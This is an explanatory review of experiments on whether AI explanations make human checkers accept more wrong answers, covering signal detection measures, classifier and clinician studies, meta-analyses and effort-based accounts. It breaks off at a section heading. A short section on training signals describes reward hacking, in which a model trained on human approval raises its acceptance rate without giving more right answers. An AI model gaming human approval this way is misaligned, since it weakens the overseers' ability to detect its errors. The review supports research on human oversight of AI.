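# Do persuasive AI explanations make people worse at spotting wrong answers?

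## How can one tell whether an explanation has lowered error detection?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical scans, answer exam questions or write computer code often ask a person to check the output before anyone acts on it. Many AI systems supply an explanation with the answer. For a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as malignant and benign, the explanation may consist of the words or image regions that most influenced the result. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its explanation in prose. Designers hope that a person who sees the grounds for an answer will notice when they are weak, but a plausible explanation might instead make a wrong answer harder to recognise.

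The question matters for regulation as well as design. The European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes applications (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AI advice*), and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that reliable error detection is crucial to effective oversight. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use AI advice, with and without explanations, but the results are hard to compare without knowing what each experiment measured. Some common measures can suggest an improvement even when people caught fewer errors.

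### The basic experiment

In the simplest design, participants see a question, an AI system's answer and, in some conditions, an explanation of that answer. They then accept or reject the answer, and the researchers compare each decision with the correct answer, which they already know. Some of the AI's answers are right and others are wrong, so a participant can accept or reject a right answer, or accept or reject a wrong one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses this scheme and calls accepting a wrong answer "overreliance".

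The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that a participant judges correct, and error detection is one minus this rate. The correct acceptance rate is the share of right AI answers that the participant judges correct. A good checker has a high correct acceptance rate and a low false acceptance rate. Both rates are 100% for someone who accepts every answer and 0% for someone who rejects every answer, so both are needed to tell how well a person separates right answers from wrong ones.

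Overreliance is a behavior, distinct from how much people say they trust a system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, since a person in a hurry may accept an answer from a system they do not much trust. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a test of whether people accept wrong recommendations. They also use the term for delegating tasks that people should not delegate, but an accept-or-reject experiment can measure only the narrower sense, accepting a wrong recommendation.

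### What overall accuracy can hide

Many studies report how often the participant's final verdict was correct. Consider an invented example. People who see only the AI's answer accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. People who also see an explanation accept 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy depends on these two rates and on p, the share of the AI's answers that are right:

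overall accuracy = p × correct acceptance + (1 − p) × (1 − false acceptance)

| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance rate | 70% | 85% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | 68% | 76% |
| Overall accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | 65% | 62.5% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted, AI right 80% of the time | 12.5% | 15% |
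| Wrong answers among those accepted, AI right 50% of the time | 36% | 41% |

The explanation has the same effect on people in both cases, but it looks helpful with the better AI and harmful with the worse one. Out of 100 answers from the AI that is right 80% of the time, 20 are wrong. People catch 12 of those without the explanation and 8 with it. They also accept 12 more right answers with the explanation, so overall accuracy rises. With these rates, the explanation raises overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. An experimenter who used a fairly accurate AI and looked only at overall accuracy would report a success, even though people had missed 50% more errors.

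In the 80% case, a person who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80%, more than the 76% scored by people who read the explanations. When the AI is accurate, any feature that makes people more compliant therefore raises their scores. For this reason, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose an AI about as accurate as their participants. They had noticed that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations used AI systems that outperformed people.

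The last two rows of the table show a quantity that readers easily confuse with the false acceptance rate. The false acceptance rate starts from the wrong answers and asks how many of them the person accepted. One can also start from the accepted answers and ask how many of them are wrong:

wrong among accepted = (1 − p) × false acceptance ÷ [p × correct acceptance + (1 − p) × false acceptance]

With the explanation, the false acceptance rate is 60% for both AI systems, but 15% of the accepted answers are wrong in one case and 41% in the other. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose an organisation replaces an AI that is right half the time and gives no explanations with one that is right 80% of the time and explains its answers. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 36% to 15%, while the false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 60%. Someone who uses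 the accepted answers would welcome the change, but the improvement came entirely from the AI's higher accuracy, and the human check became weaker.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

False acceptance can rise because people have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because they have become more willing to accept any answer. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which they first used in experiments where listeners had to say whether a faint tone was present. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the theory and give its formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

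Applied to AI answers, the theory works as follows. Each answer gives the person an impression of how well supported it is. Right answers seem better supported on average, but the impressions vary, so some wrong answers seem stronger than some right ones. Plotted on one axis, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong answers and one, further to the right, for right answers. The person accepts an answer when the impression exceeds some cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The acceptance threshold is the position of the cut-off. From the two acceptance rates one can estimate both:

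d′ = z(correct acceptance) − z(false acceptance)

c = −½ [z(correct acceptance) + z(false acceptance)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and a larger d′ means the person tells them apart better. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting answers, and a c of 0 means no leaning either way.

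In the invented example, d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78, without the explanation and 1.036 − 0.253, again about 0.78, with it. Neither figure depends on how often the AI is right. Meanwhile, c falls from −0.14 to −0.64. People tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, and error detection falls from 60% to 40% only because their threshold for accepting answers is lower. Subtracting false acceptance from correct acceptance would wrongly suggest a decline in judgment, because the difference shrinks from 30 points to 25. Stanislaw and Todorov list this difference, along with the overall proportion correct, among the measures that mix discrimination with threshold.

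The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' threshold, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had become less able to see the faults. Something similar may hold for people who check AI answers. A warning or a penalty for missed errors could raise a threshold that had dropped, but it would do little for people who could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

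AI advice can shift the threshold in this way. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from pre-generated GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But participants who received a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those who worked without AI, and people with more knowledge of the task showed the same shift. The experiment did not directly measure error detection, because a "hit" meant spotting a real theme, whatever the AI had recommended, so a false acceptance rate can't be worked out from its threshold.

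Research on fake news shows how results can mislead when nobody separates a change in threshold from a change in the ability to tell true from false. Several studies had presented the *Bad News* game as a way to protect players against misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* recounts that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then reanalysed the available data with signal detection methods. In all but two cases, they found that players had become more suspicious of news in general but no better at telling true from false. The players' threshold for believing news had risen, whereas the threshold in the invented example fell.

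A change in c can also have more than one cause. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points out that the game might have made players demand more evidence or might have made every item seem less true, and that the data could not distinguish the two. The same ambiguity applies to explanations. A fluent paragraph might lead people to relax their standard, or it might add the same amount of apparent support to right and wrong answers, which would move both bell curves to the right and leave the cut-off where it was. In the example, a shift of about half a standard deviation would produce the figures in the table. The formulas give the same c either way, so "a lower threshold" has to cover both possibilities.

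The formulas also assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ otherwise depends on the threshold, and that testing the assumption requires participants to rate their confidence on a scale, not just accept or reject answers. A rate of 0% or 100% is also a problem because z is then infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. A participant who rejects all of five wrong answers then gets a false acceptance rate of 8%, while one who rejects all of ten gets 4.5%. This difference alone changes d′ by about 0.3, so experiments with few wrong answers per person give rather rough values.

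### What the figures are a share of

Researchers have not agreed on one way to measure overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found the measures fragmented. Most of those studies used a sequential design, in which the participant first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and may switch, so researchers can count only the changed answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where the user and the AI disagreed at first and the AI was wrong, and defines overreliance as the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studies teams that answer questions together with AI, looks at cases where the humans were right at first and reports that the AI misled them in 1.7% of those.

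The same behaviour can produce very different figures depending on the measure. Suppose an AI answers 500 two-option questions, getting 400 right and 100 wrong, and a person working alone would get 65% of each group right. Of the 100 wrong AI answers, the person already agrees with 35 and switches to 5 more, so the false acceptance rate is 40%. By the measure in *Adjust for Trust*, overreliance is 5 out of the 65 wrong AI answers the person did not already agree with, or about 8%. By the measure in *AI, Take the Wheel*, it is 5 out of the 325 questions on which the person started out right, or 1.5%.

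Berger and colleagues use the d′ and c formulas given above but likewise count only disagreements. Across ten datasets, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. They leaned towards rejecting advice, but this apparent evidence against overreliance is incomplete because the count leaves out every wrong AI answer that matched the person's own mistake. An explanation could do harm in those cases by confirming the mistake. In 16 conditions with explanations, the same analysis found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or threshold.

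Studies also differ in which response they count as positive. Langer and colleagues count reporting an error as positive, so their bias measure describes a tendency to report errors. Reversing the labels flips the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.

### Compared with what?

To tell whether an explanation lowered error detection, one also needs to know what the comparison group saw. If that group had no AI, the comparison measures the effect of the answer and the explanation together. A rise in errors then does not show that the explanation caused it, because the answer alone can influence people. If the group saw only the AI's answer, the difference is due to the explanation. The invented example used this comparison for that reason, and Vasconcelos and colleagues used it too.

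Benk and Miller's experiment shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. The threshold was 0.34 lower than in the group without AI for participants who saw a recommendation with an explanation and cues about uncertainty, and 0.19 lower for those who saw the recommendation alone. The recommendation could therefore account for more than half of the 0.34 difference, leaving roughly 0.15 for the explanation and the cues.

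A third comparison gives the other participants the answer and the AI's confidence, for example "84% sure". This is a harder test for the explanation, because a confidence figure takes almost no time to read and may already warn people about doubtful answers. If people catch more errors with an explanation than with the answer alone, but no more than with the answer and a confidence figure, the explanation has added little beyond what the figure provides. Two experiments can therefore report opposite effects of explanations without contradicting each other, if one compared them with no help and the other with a confidence figure.

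### Approval as a training signal

Acceptance rates also matter for training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that score highly. Since human ratings are slow and expensive, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and use its scores instead. Reward hacking is a rise in the reward without any improvement at the intended task. Suppose the reward were acceptance by a human checker. Its average would be p × correct acceptance + (1 − p) × false acceptance. In the invented example, the average for the AI that is right 80% of the time would rise from 64% to 80%, although the AI gave no more right answers than before. Training could raise the reward in this way or by making more answers right, and Wen and colleagues ran the best-known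 experiment on which of the two occurs.

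## Did explanations of classifier recommendations increase acceptance of wrong ones?

In May 2021, Bansal and colleagues presented large experiments in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, including wrong ones. Earlier studies had reported that explanations could lead people to follow incorrect AI suggestions, and psychologists knew that one person's explanation can persuade another even when it is wrong. Some of the earlier evidence, such as a study of data scientists who overtrusted their models, relied on ratings of trust. As far as Bansal and colleagues knew, theirs were the first large studies to show the effect in people's final decisions. The AI systems were classifiers of that period, and the explanations were highlighted words or a sentence or two written by a person, so the results may not apply to a language model's fluent explanations.

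### Reviews and law-school questions

The researchers recruited 1,626 people through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, a second did the same for 50 book reviews, and a third answered 20 four-option logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions, so each participant saw 8 wrong recommendations among 50 reviews or 7 among 20 law questions. In pilot tests, people working alone had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on law questions. Participants learned after every review whether they had decided correctly, and those who scored above 90% earned a bonus, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

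The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence figure, and the other groups saw an explanation as well. A one-sided explanation of a review highlighted the words that had contributed to the classifier's answer. A two-sided explanation also highlighted, in a second colour, the words that favoured the opposite answer. In a further condition, called adaptive, the explanation was one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was not.

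The researchers found no automated method that could produce reasonable explanations for the law questions, so one of them wrote the explanations by hand. For the correct option, that researcher shortened the explanation in a test-preparation book to at most two sentences, then wrote an argument of similar length and tone for each wrong option. The law questions therefore tested the effect of persuasive human writing attached to an AI's answer, including when that answer was wrong.

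Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, list the mean accuracy of the participants' final decisions in each condition:

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Recommendation and confidence figure | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
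| The same, with a one-sided explanation | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| The same, with a two-sided explanation | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| The same, with an adaptive explanation | 88% | 92% | 70% |

People who had the AI's help did better than people alone or the AI alone on all three tasks. Explanations produced no further improvement distinguishable from chance. Comparing one-sided explanations with the confidence figure gave p-values of 0.24 on beer reviews, 0.22 on book reviews and 0.64 on law questions.

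On beer reviews and law questions, one-sided explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. An earlier pilot study on beer reviews, with a simpler classifier and 50 people per condition, found the same pattern. The exact size of the harm is hard to determine because the paper presents this split mainly in a chart, and the significance tests in its text are for overall accuracy.

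Overall accuracy was unlikely to reveal whether explanations made participants accept more wrong recommendations. Among the reviews, 8 recommendations were wrong and 42 were right. A participant who accepted one more wrong recommendation would lose 12.5 percentage points of error detection but only 2 points of overall accuracy, and accepting one more right recommendation would make up those 2 points. Acceptance of wrong recommendations could therefore have risen considerably even though the averages in the table are flat.

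The beer reviews give more direct evidence than the four-option questions. They have only two possible labels, so anyone who decides wrongly when the AI is wrong has accepted its answer. On a four-option question, a person can reject the AI's wrong option and choose another wrong one, so lower accuracy is only an indirect sign of more acceptance. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. A lower acceptance threshold would produce this pattern, but they did not calculate d′ and so did not test whether people's ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones had stayed the same.

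### The exception on book reviews

On book reviews, by contrast, people with one-sided explanations did 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on this task were easy to see, since most people working alone had judged the same reviews correctly. Participants may have noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less, despite the persuasive effect of the explanations. A sample of participants' descriptions of how they worked fits this account: 30% of people on the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on the beer task and 11% on the law questions. One person on the book task tried following the advice for a few rounds and gave up after two wrong answers.

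The researchers offer this account only as a possibility, and it is incomplete. People in the comparison group judged the same reviews and got the same feedback, so they had as much reason to distrust the AI. If the explanations helped, the highlights themselves must have contributed something, perhaps by showing that the classifier had relied on the wrong words. One participant became cautious for that reason, writing that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times". The difference could also be due to chance. If the 5% means percentage points, it amounts to less than half a review per person.

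### Better explanations and opposing evidence

The researchers used the reviews to test whether poor explanations were to blame. One of them chose the highlighted phrases for a second adaptive condition. Participants liked these highlights better than the AI's, and on beer reviews 53% called them useful, compared with 38% for the AI's. Their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

Showing evidence for both labels looked more promising, because in the pilot it raised reliance on wrong recommendations less than one-sided explanations did. The adaptive condition was designed to show these two-sided explanations where they were most needed. On the review tasks it came close, since seven of the eight wrong recommendations fell in the half of the reviews where the AI was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often on that half, but overall accuracy did not rise. The same 25 reviews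 also contained 18 right recommendations, so general doubt could cause more errors than it prevented.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Explanations do harm if people accept more wrong answers with them than without them. If people accept just as many, the explanations have only failed to help, but that is still serious where a regulator or hospital relies on them as a safeguard. Regulatory guidance had recently called for medical AI to include explanations so that clinicians could catch a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations helped clinicians do this, using 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

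Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. The first two cases came without AI and established a baseline. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see image-based explanations along with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, the accuracy score was the share of diagnostic assessments that were correct, with three per case.

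Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from it in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' scores by 11.3 points, and explanations did not make up the loss. Clinicians who saw explanations of the biased model scored 2.3 points higher than those who did not, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have done a small additional harm, had no effect or given a moderate benefit. Even a 7.2-point gain would have fallen well short of the loss.

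These results do not repeat the pattern from the beer reviews. A lower acceptance threshold should raise accuracy with a good model and reduce it with a bad one, but clinicians with explanations scored slightly higher in both cases. The differences are too small to conclude much from. The experiment also doesn't provide a false acceptance rate, because it measured the accuracy of diagnoses, and a biased model can still be right about some of the three diseases in a case. Bad predictions made trained professionals considerably less accurate even though they had the full clinical picture, and the explanations gave them no clear protection.

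A smaller study of medical images also found little gain from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant. Because the map always came last, its result would also include any benefit from looking at the scan again. The averages combine right and wrong predictions, so a change in how often the neurosurgeons caught wrong ones could have gone unnoticed here too.

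### How general is the effect?

Before Bansal and colleagues published, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) had reported a contrary result in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They found that people could tell to some extent when an AI was right and when it was wrong, and that explanations did not significantly change this. Participants predicted people's incomes from census data and whether defendants would reoffend, with if-then rules as explanations. According to Schemmer and colleagues, Alufaisan and Marusich suspected that the rules gave people too much information. If so, people may have ignored the rules, which would then have neither helped nor misled them.

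Other experiments had results similar to those of the beer-review study. Schemmer and colleagues describe one by van der Waa and colleagues in which people chose insulin doses for a diabetic patient. Participants followed the AI significantly more often when it gave rules or examples, whether or not its advice was correct, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues asked 121 people to approve or refuse loans with the help of an AI that was right on eight applications and wrong on four. Some participants also saw the AI's prediction of how much money each choice would make or lose. These participants followed its recommendations more often than people who saw no explanation, and the increase was larger when the AI was wrong.

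If explanations mainly increased acceptance of wrong recommendations, people would have become worse at telling right ones from wrong ones, as well as more willing to accept recommendations. Jakubik and colleagues saw a tendency in that direction. Unlike highlighted words, a forecast in dollars shows people what they could lose by disagreeing, and it gives them little they can use to check the forecast. But this was a pilot study with three groups and four wrong recommendations per person, and the researchers call its findings preliminary.

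Showing people examples of similar cases has had opposite effects in different studies. In an experiment by Buçinca and co-workers, people judged from photographs whether a meal exceeded a given fat content. Those who saw examples were better at spotting the AI's errors, although participants preferred and trusted rule-based explanations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared highlighted features, examples and a combination of the two among 274 people. None improved reliance compared with the AI's advice alone, and the styles that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong recommendations, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand. The kind of explanation evidently does not determine whether people accept wrong recommendations. Vasconcelos and colleagues have proposed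 that this depends on how much effort it takes to check the explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of 11 comparisons, from nine articles, between AI advice with explanations and AI advice alone. To combine results from different tasks, they divided the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. The pooled effect on accuracy was 0.07 standard deviations in favour of explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so it could easily be zero. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in another study would probably lie, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points, explanations could lower accuracy by 6 points in one setting and raise it by 7 in another.

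Those 11 comparisons don't include Bansal's experiments, the best-known case of harm, so the pooled estimate of what explanations add excludes them. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence figure as an explanation, so by their definition Bansal's study had no group that received AI advice alone.

Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, drew on three times as many articles ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). Pooled results from 7,706 participants showed that adding explanations to the advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, or roughly one percentage point of accuracy. The interval, 0.01 to 0.16, just excluded zero. The gain came disproportionately from weaker studies, such as those that did not make clear how they had assigned people to groups. The effect was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias,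 compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero.

The results varied less than the earlier meta-analysis suggested. About half of the variation between comparisons in Haag's data was more than sampling error would produce, but that share dropped to 15% when he removed five unusual results, and the average barely changed. A very small accuracy benefit, or none, is therefore fairly typical of the published experiments. Highlighted features, examples and "what would have to change" explanations did not differ significantly from one another.

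Neither meta-analysis pooled the false acceptance rate, which can rise even as accuracy improves. Checking for such a rise would require at least the AI's accuracy in each experiment, which Haag could not include in his analysis because most studies did not report factors of this kind or varied too little in them. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, which found no clear overall pattern, comes closer to measuring false acceptance but leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The claim that explanations of classifier recommendations generally increase acceptance of wrong ones therefore rests on individual experiments. Several found an increase, at least one found a decrease, and many did not report the figures needed to check.

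## Why would an explanation make a wrong answer harder to reject?

Researchers have suggested several reasons why an explanation might make a wrong answer harder to reject. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Fluent prose may feel true because it is easy to read. Or people may accept wrong answers to avoid the effort of checking them, unless the explanation makes checking easy enough. Any theory also has to account for the experiments in which explanations did no harm, such as the one on book reviews.

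These accounts lead to different predictions. If the mere presence of an explanation matters, one with no content should raise acceptance about as much as a good one, for right and wrong answers alike. If fluency matters, a polished explanation should convince more people than a clumsy one with the same content. If effort matters, the explanation's effect should depend on how hard the question is, how hard the explanation is to check, and what people stand to lose from a mistake.

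### Empty explanations

The idea that an explanation can persuade people just by being there goes back to an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and two co-workers ran at a library photocopier in the 1970s. A researcher asked people for permission to use the machine before them. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if no reason was given, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information. Jakubik and colleagues describe a similar hypothesis about AI, that people treat explanations as a general sign of competence and then follow recommendations without examining them.

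Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, repeated the photocopier test with a mock-up nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for a "mother" who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and for lunch the app recommended a salad. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was. The other ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Both groups that saw explanations gave higher median ratings on all but one of the trust questions. Four people in each of those groups chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

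This is weak evidence about wrong answers. Choosing the salad was not an error, since the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives would affect her weight loss too much. With ten people per group, chance would produce a split as uneven as zero and four about 9% of the time. The supposedly empty explanation also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who followed it said they wanted the best result for the mother. Jakubik and colleagues cite stronger behavioural evidence from an earlier study, in which people followed an AI significantly more often when it gave explanations, even ones with random content.

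*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of whether fluent prose makes a wrong answer harder to reject. Eighty people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw the answers of a supposed AI, which was right half the time, and could change their guesses. Half of the people also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them plausible, but people who read explanations were no more likely to give in to the AI. When it disagreed with a correct guess, people switched to its wrong answer 9% of the time without explanations and 7% with them. Those who read explanations reported slightly more trust, but only 31 of the 80 participants filled in the trust questionnaire.

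The experiment was a weak test of fluency. Participants had already committed to an answer, and only 17 of the 80 ever switched. The switching rates, like Berger and colleagues' figures, cover only disagreements.

### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it, much as they do with other mental work, and they need not do so consciously. The researchers put this in words, but it can also be written as a formula. Let p be the chance, as the person sees it, that the AI is right, and L the loss from accepting a wrong answer. Someone who accepts without checking expects to lose (1 − p) × L. Checking costs effort c and catches a wrong answer with probability d, which reduces the expected loss to (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. The saving has to exceed the effort, so a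 person checks when

(1 − p) × L × d > c

This assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer. In the invented case below, a mistake costs $10, and effort is measured by what the reader would pay to avoid it. The explanation makes errors easier to catch and reduces the effort of checking, but it also makes the AI seem more reliable. One reader is mildly impressed by the explanation and the other is very impressed.

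| | No explanation | Explanation, mildly impressed reader | Explanation, very impressed reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that the AI is right (p) | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Chance that checking catches an error (d) | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Effort of checking (c) | $0.80 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Expected saving from checking | $1.00 | $0.70 | $0.35 |
| Does the person check? | Yes | Yes | No |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 30% | 100% |

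The same explanation lowers one reader's false acceptance rate from 50% to 30% and raises the other's to 100%. Checking stops being worthwhile once p passes about 93%. In a group with both kinds of reader, the explanation raises the average false acceptance rate if more than about 29% of them are very impressed. An experiment that reports only the group's average could find a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on the mix.

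Presence and fluency can both raise p in the formula, so both accounts can be true. An explanation can also lower d, the chance that checking exposes an error, because someone who reads a plausible argument instead of working through the question may find nothing wrong with it. Suppose p is 90%, reading the argument takes $0.10 of effort, and reading it exposes 20% of wrong answers. The expected saving is $0.20, which exceeds the effort, so the person checks but still accepts 80% of the wrong answers.

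Not checking can be reasonable. If the AI in the first column were right 99.9% of the time and the person knew it, checking would save half a cent, and a sensible person would accept every answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) likewise treats it as appropriate to follow whichever party is more likely to be right, even when that party turns out to be wrong. However, L is only the loss to the person doing the checking. A hospital or the public may lose far more from the same mistake, and would then want checks that this person has little reason to make.

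### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effort account in five experiments with 731 people recruited on the crowdwork site Prolific. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. The mazes measured 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard).

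Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Others got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace themselves. Everyone practised with feedback and then worked without it. Participants in the first two experiments saw six wrong suggestions among 30 mazes, or three among 15 if their mazes were hard.

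The table shows how much overreliance differed between conditions, with 95% credible intervals. A negative number means that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

| Experiment | Comparison | People | Difference in overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium rather than easy mazes, suggestion only | 85 | +3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| 1 | Drawn route rather than suggestion only, easy | 170 | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) |
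| 1 | The same, medium | 170 | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) |
| 1 | The same, hard | 170 | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) |
| 2 | Drawn route rather than written directions, medium | 170 | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) |
| 2 | The same, hard | 170 | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) |
| 4 | Bonus of 50 cents rather than 1 cent, hard | 114 | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) |
| 4 | Drawn route rather than suggestion only, hard | 114 | −2.47 (−3.36 to −1.72) |

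The paper gives no unit for these figures, but they look like log-odds. If so, in the first experiment the drawn route divided the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion on hard mazes by about 5.7. Someone who would otherwise have accepted 60% of the wrong suggestions would accept about 21% with the drawn route.

Most of the results fit the effort account. People accepted more wrong suggestions when a maze was harder to solve. The drawn route helped on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy ones, where people could find the way out themselves. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too, but the interval for that effect includes zero.

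The written directions are the best evidence against the presence account. In an exploratory analysis, people who got them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no explanation, at every level of difficulty. If any explanation served as a sign of competence, people who got the directions should have accepted more. The comparison with drawn routes is weaker than it looks in the table, because the researchers recruited the written-directions group later and did not randomly assign participants to the two formats.

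Varying the bonus tested the effect of L. If p is 80% and a check always catches the error, checking is worth 0.2 cents with the one-cent bonus and 10 cents with the 50-cent one. At the experiments' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal 0.6 and 30 seconds of work. Overreliance fell with the higher bonus, as the formula predicts. But money can't have been the only motive, since the drawn route helped in the first experiment, where correct answers earned nothing extra. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

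In the third experiment, the part of a wrong route beyond the wall appeared in blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result suggests that people reject a wrong answer once its flaw is obvious.

The fifth experiment measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 19 credits more for drawn routes than for written directions (interval 10 to 28), and 17 more on medium mazes than on easy ones (5 to 29). A hundred credits were worth at most ten cents, so both differences are two cents or less. The results show that people will pay a little to save effort, which the account requires, but not that the same calculation leads them to accept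 wrong answers.

Some of the evidence fits less well. People who enjoy demanding thought should mind the effort of checking less, so the researchers expected explanations to affect them differently on hard mazes, but they found no clear sign of this. They also preregistered two earlier experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effects did not seem large, and did not report the figures. They suspect that even the longer passages were too easy to skim. The published support therefore comes only from mazes, where every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake.

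### Explanations that let people verify the answer

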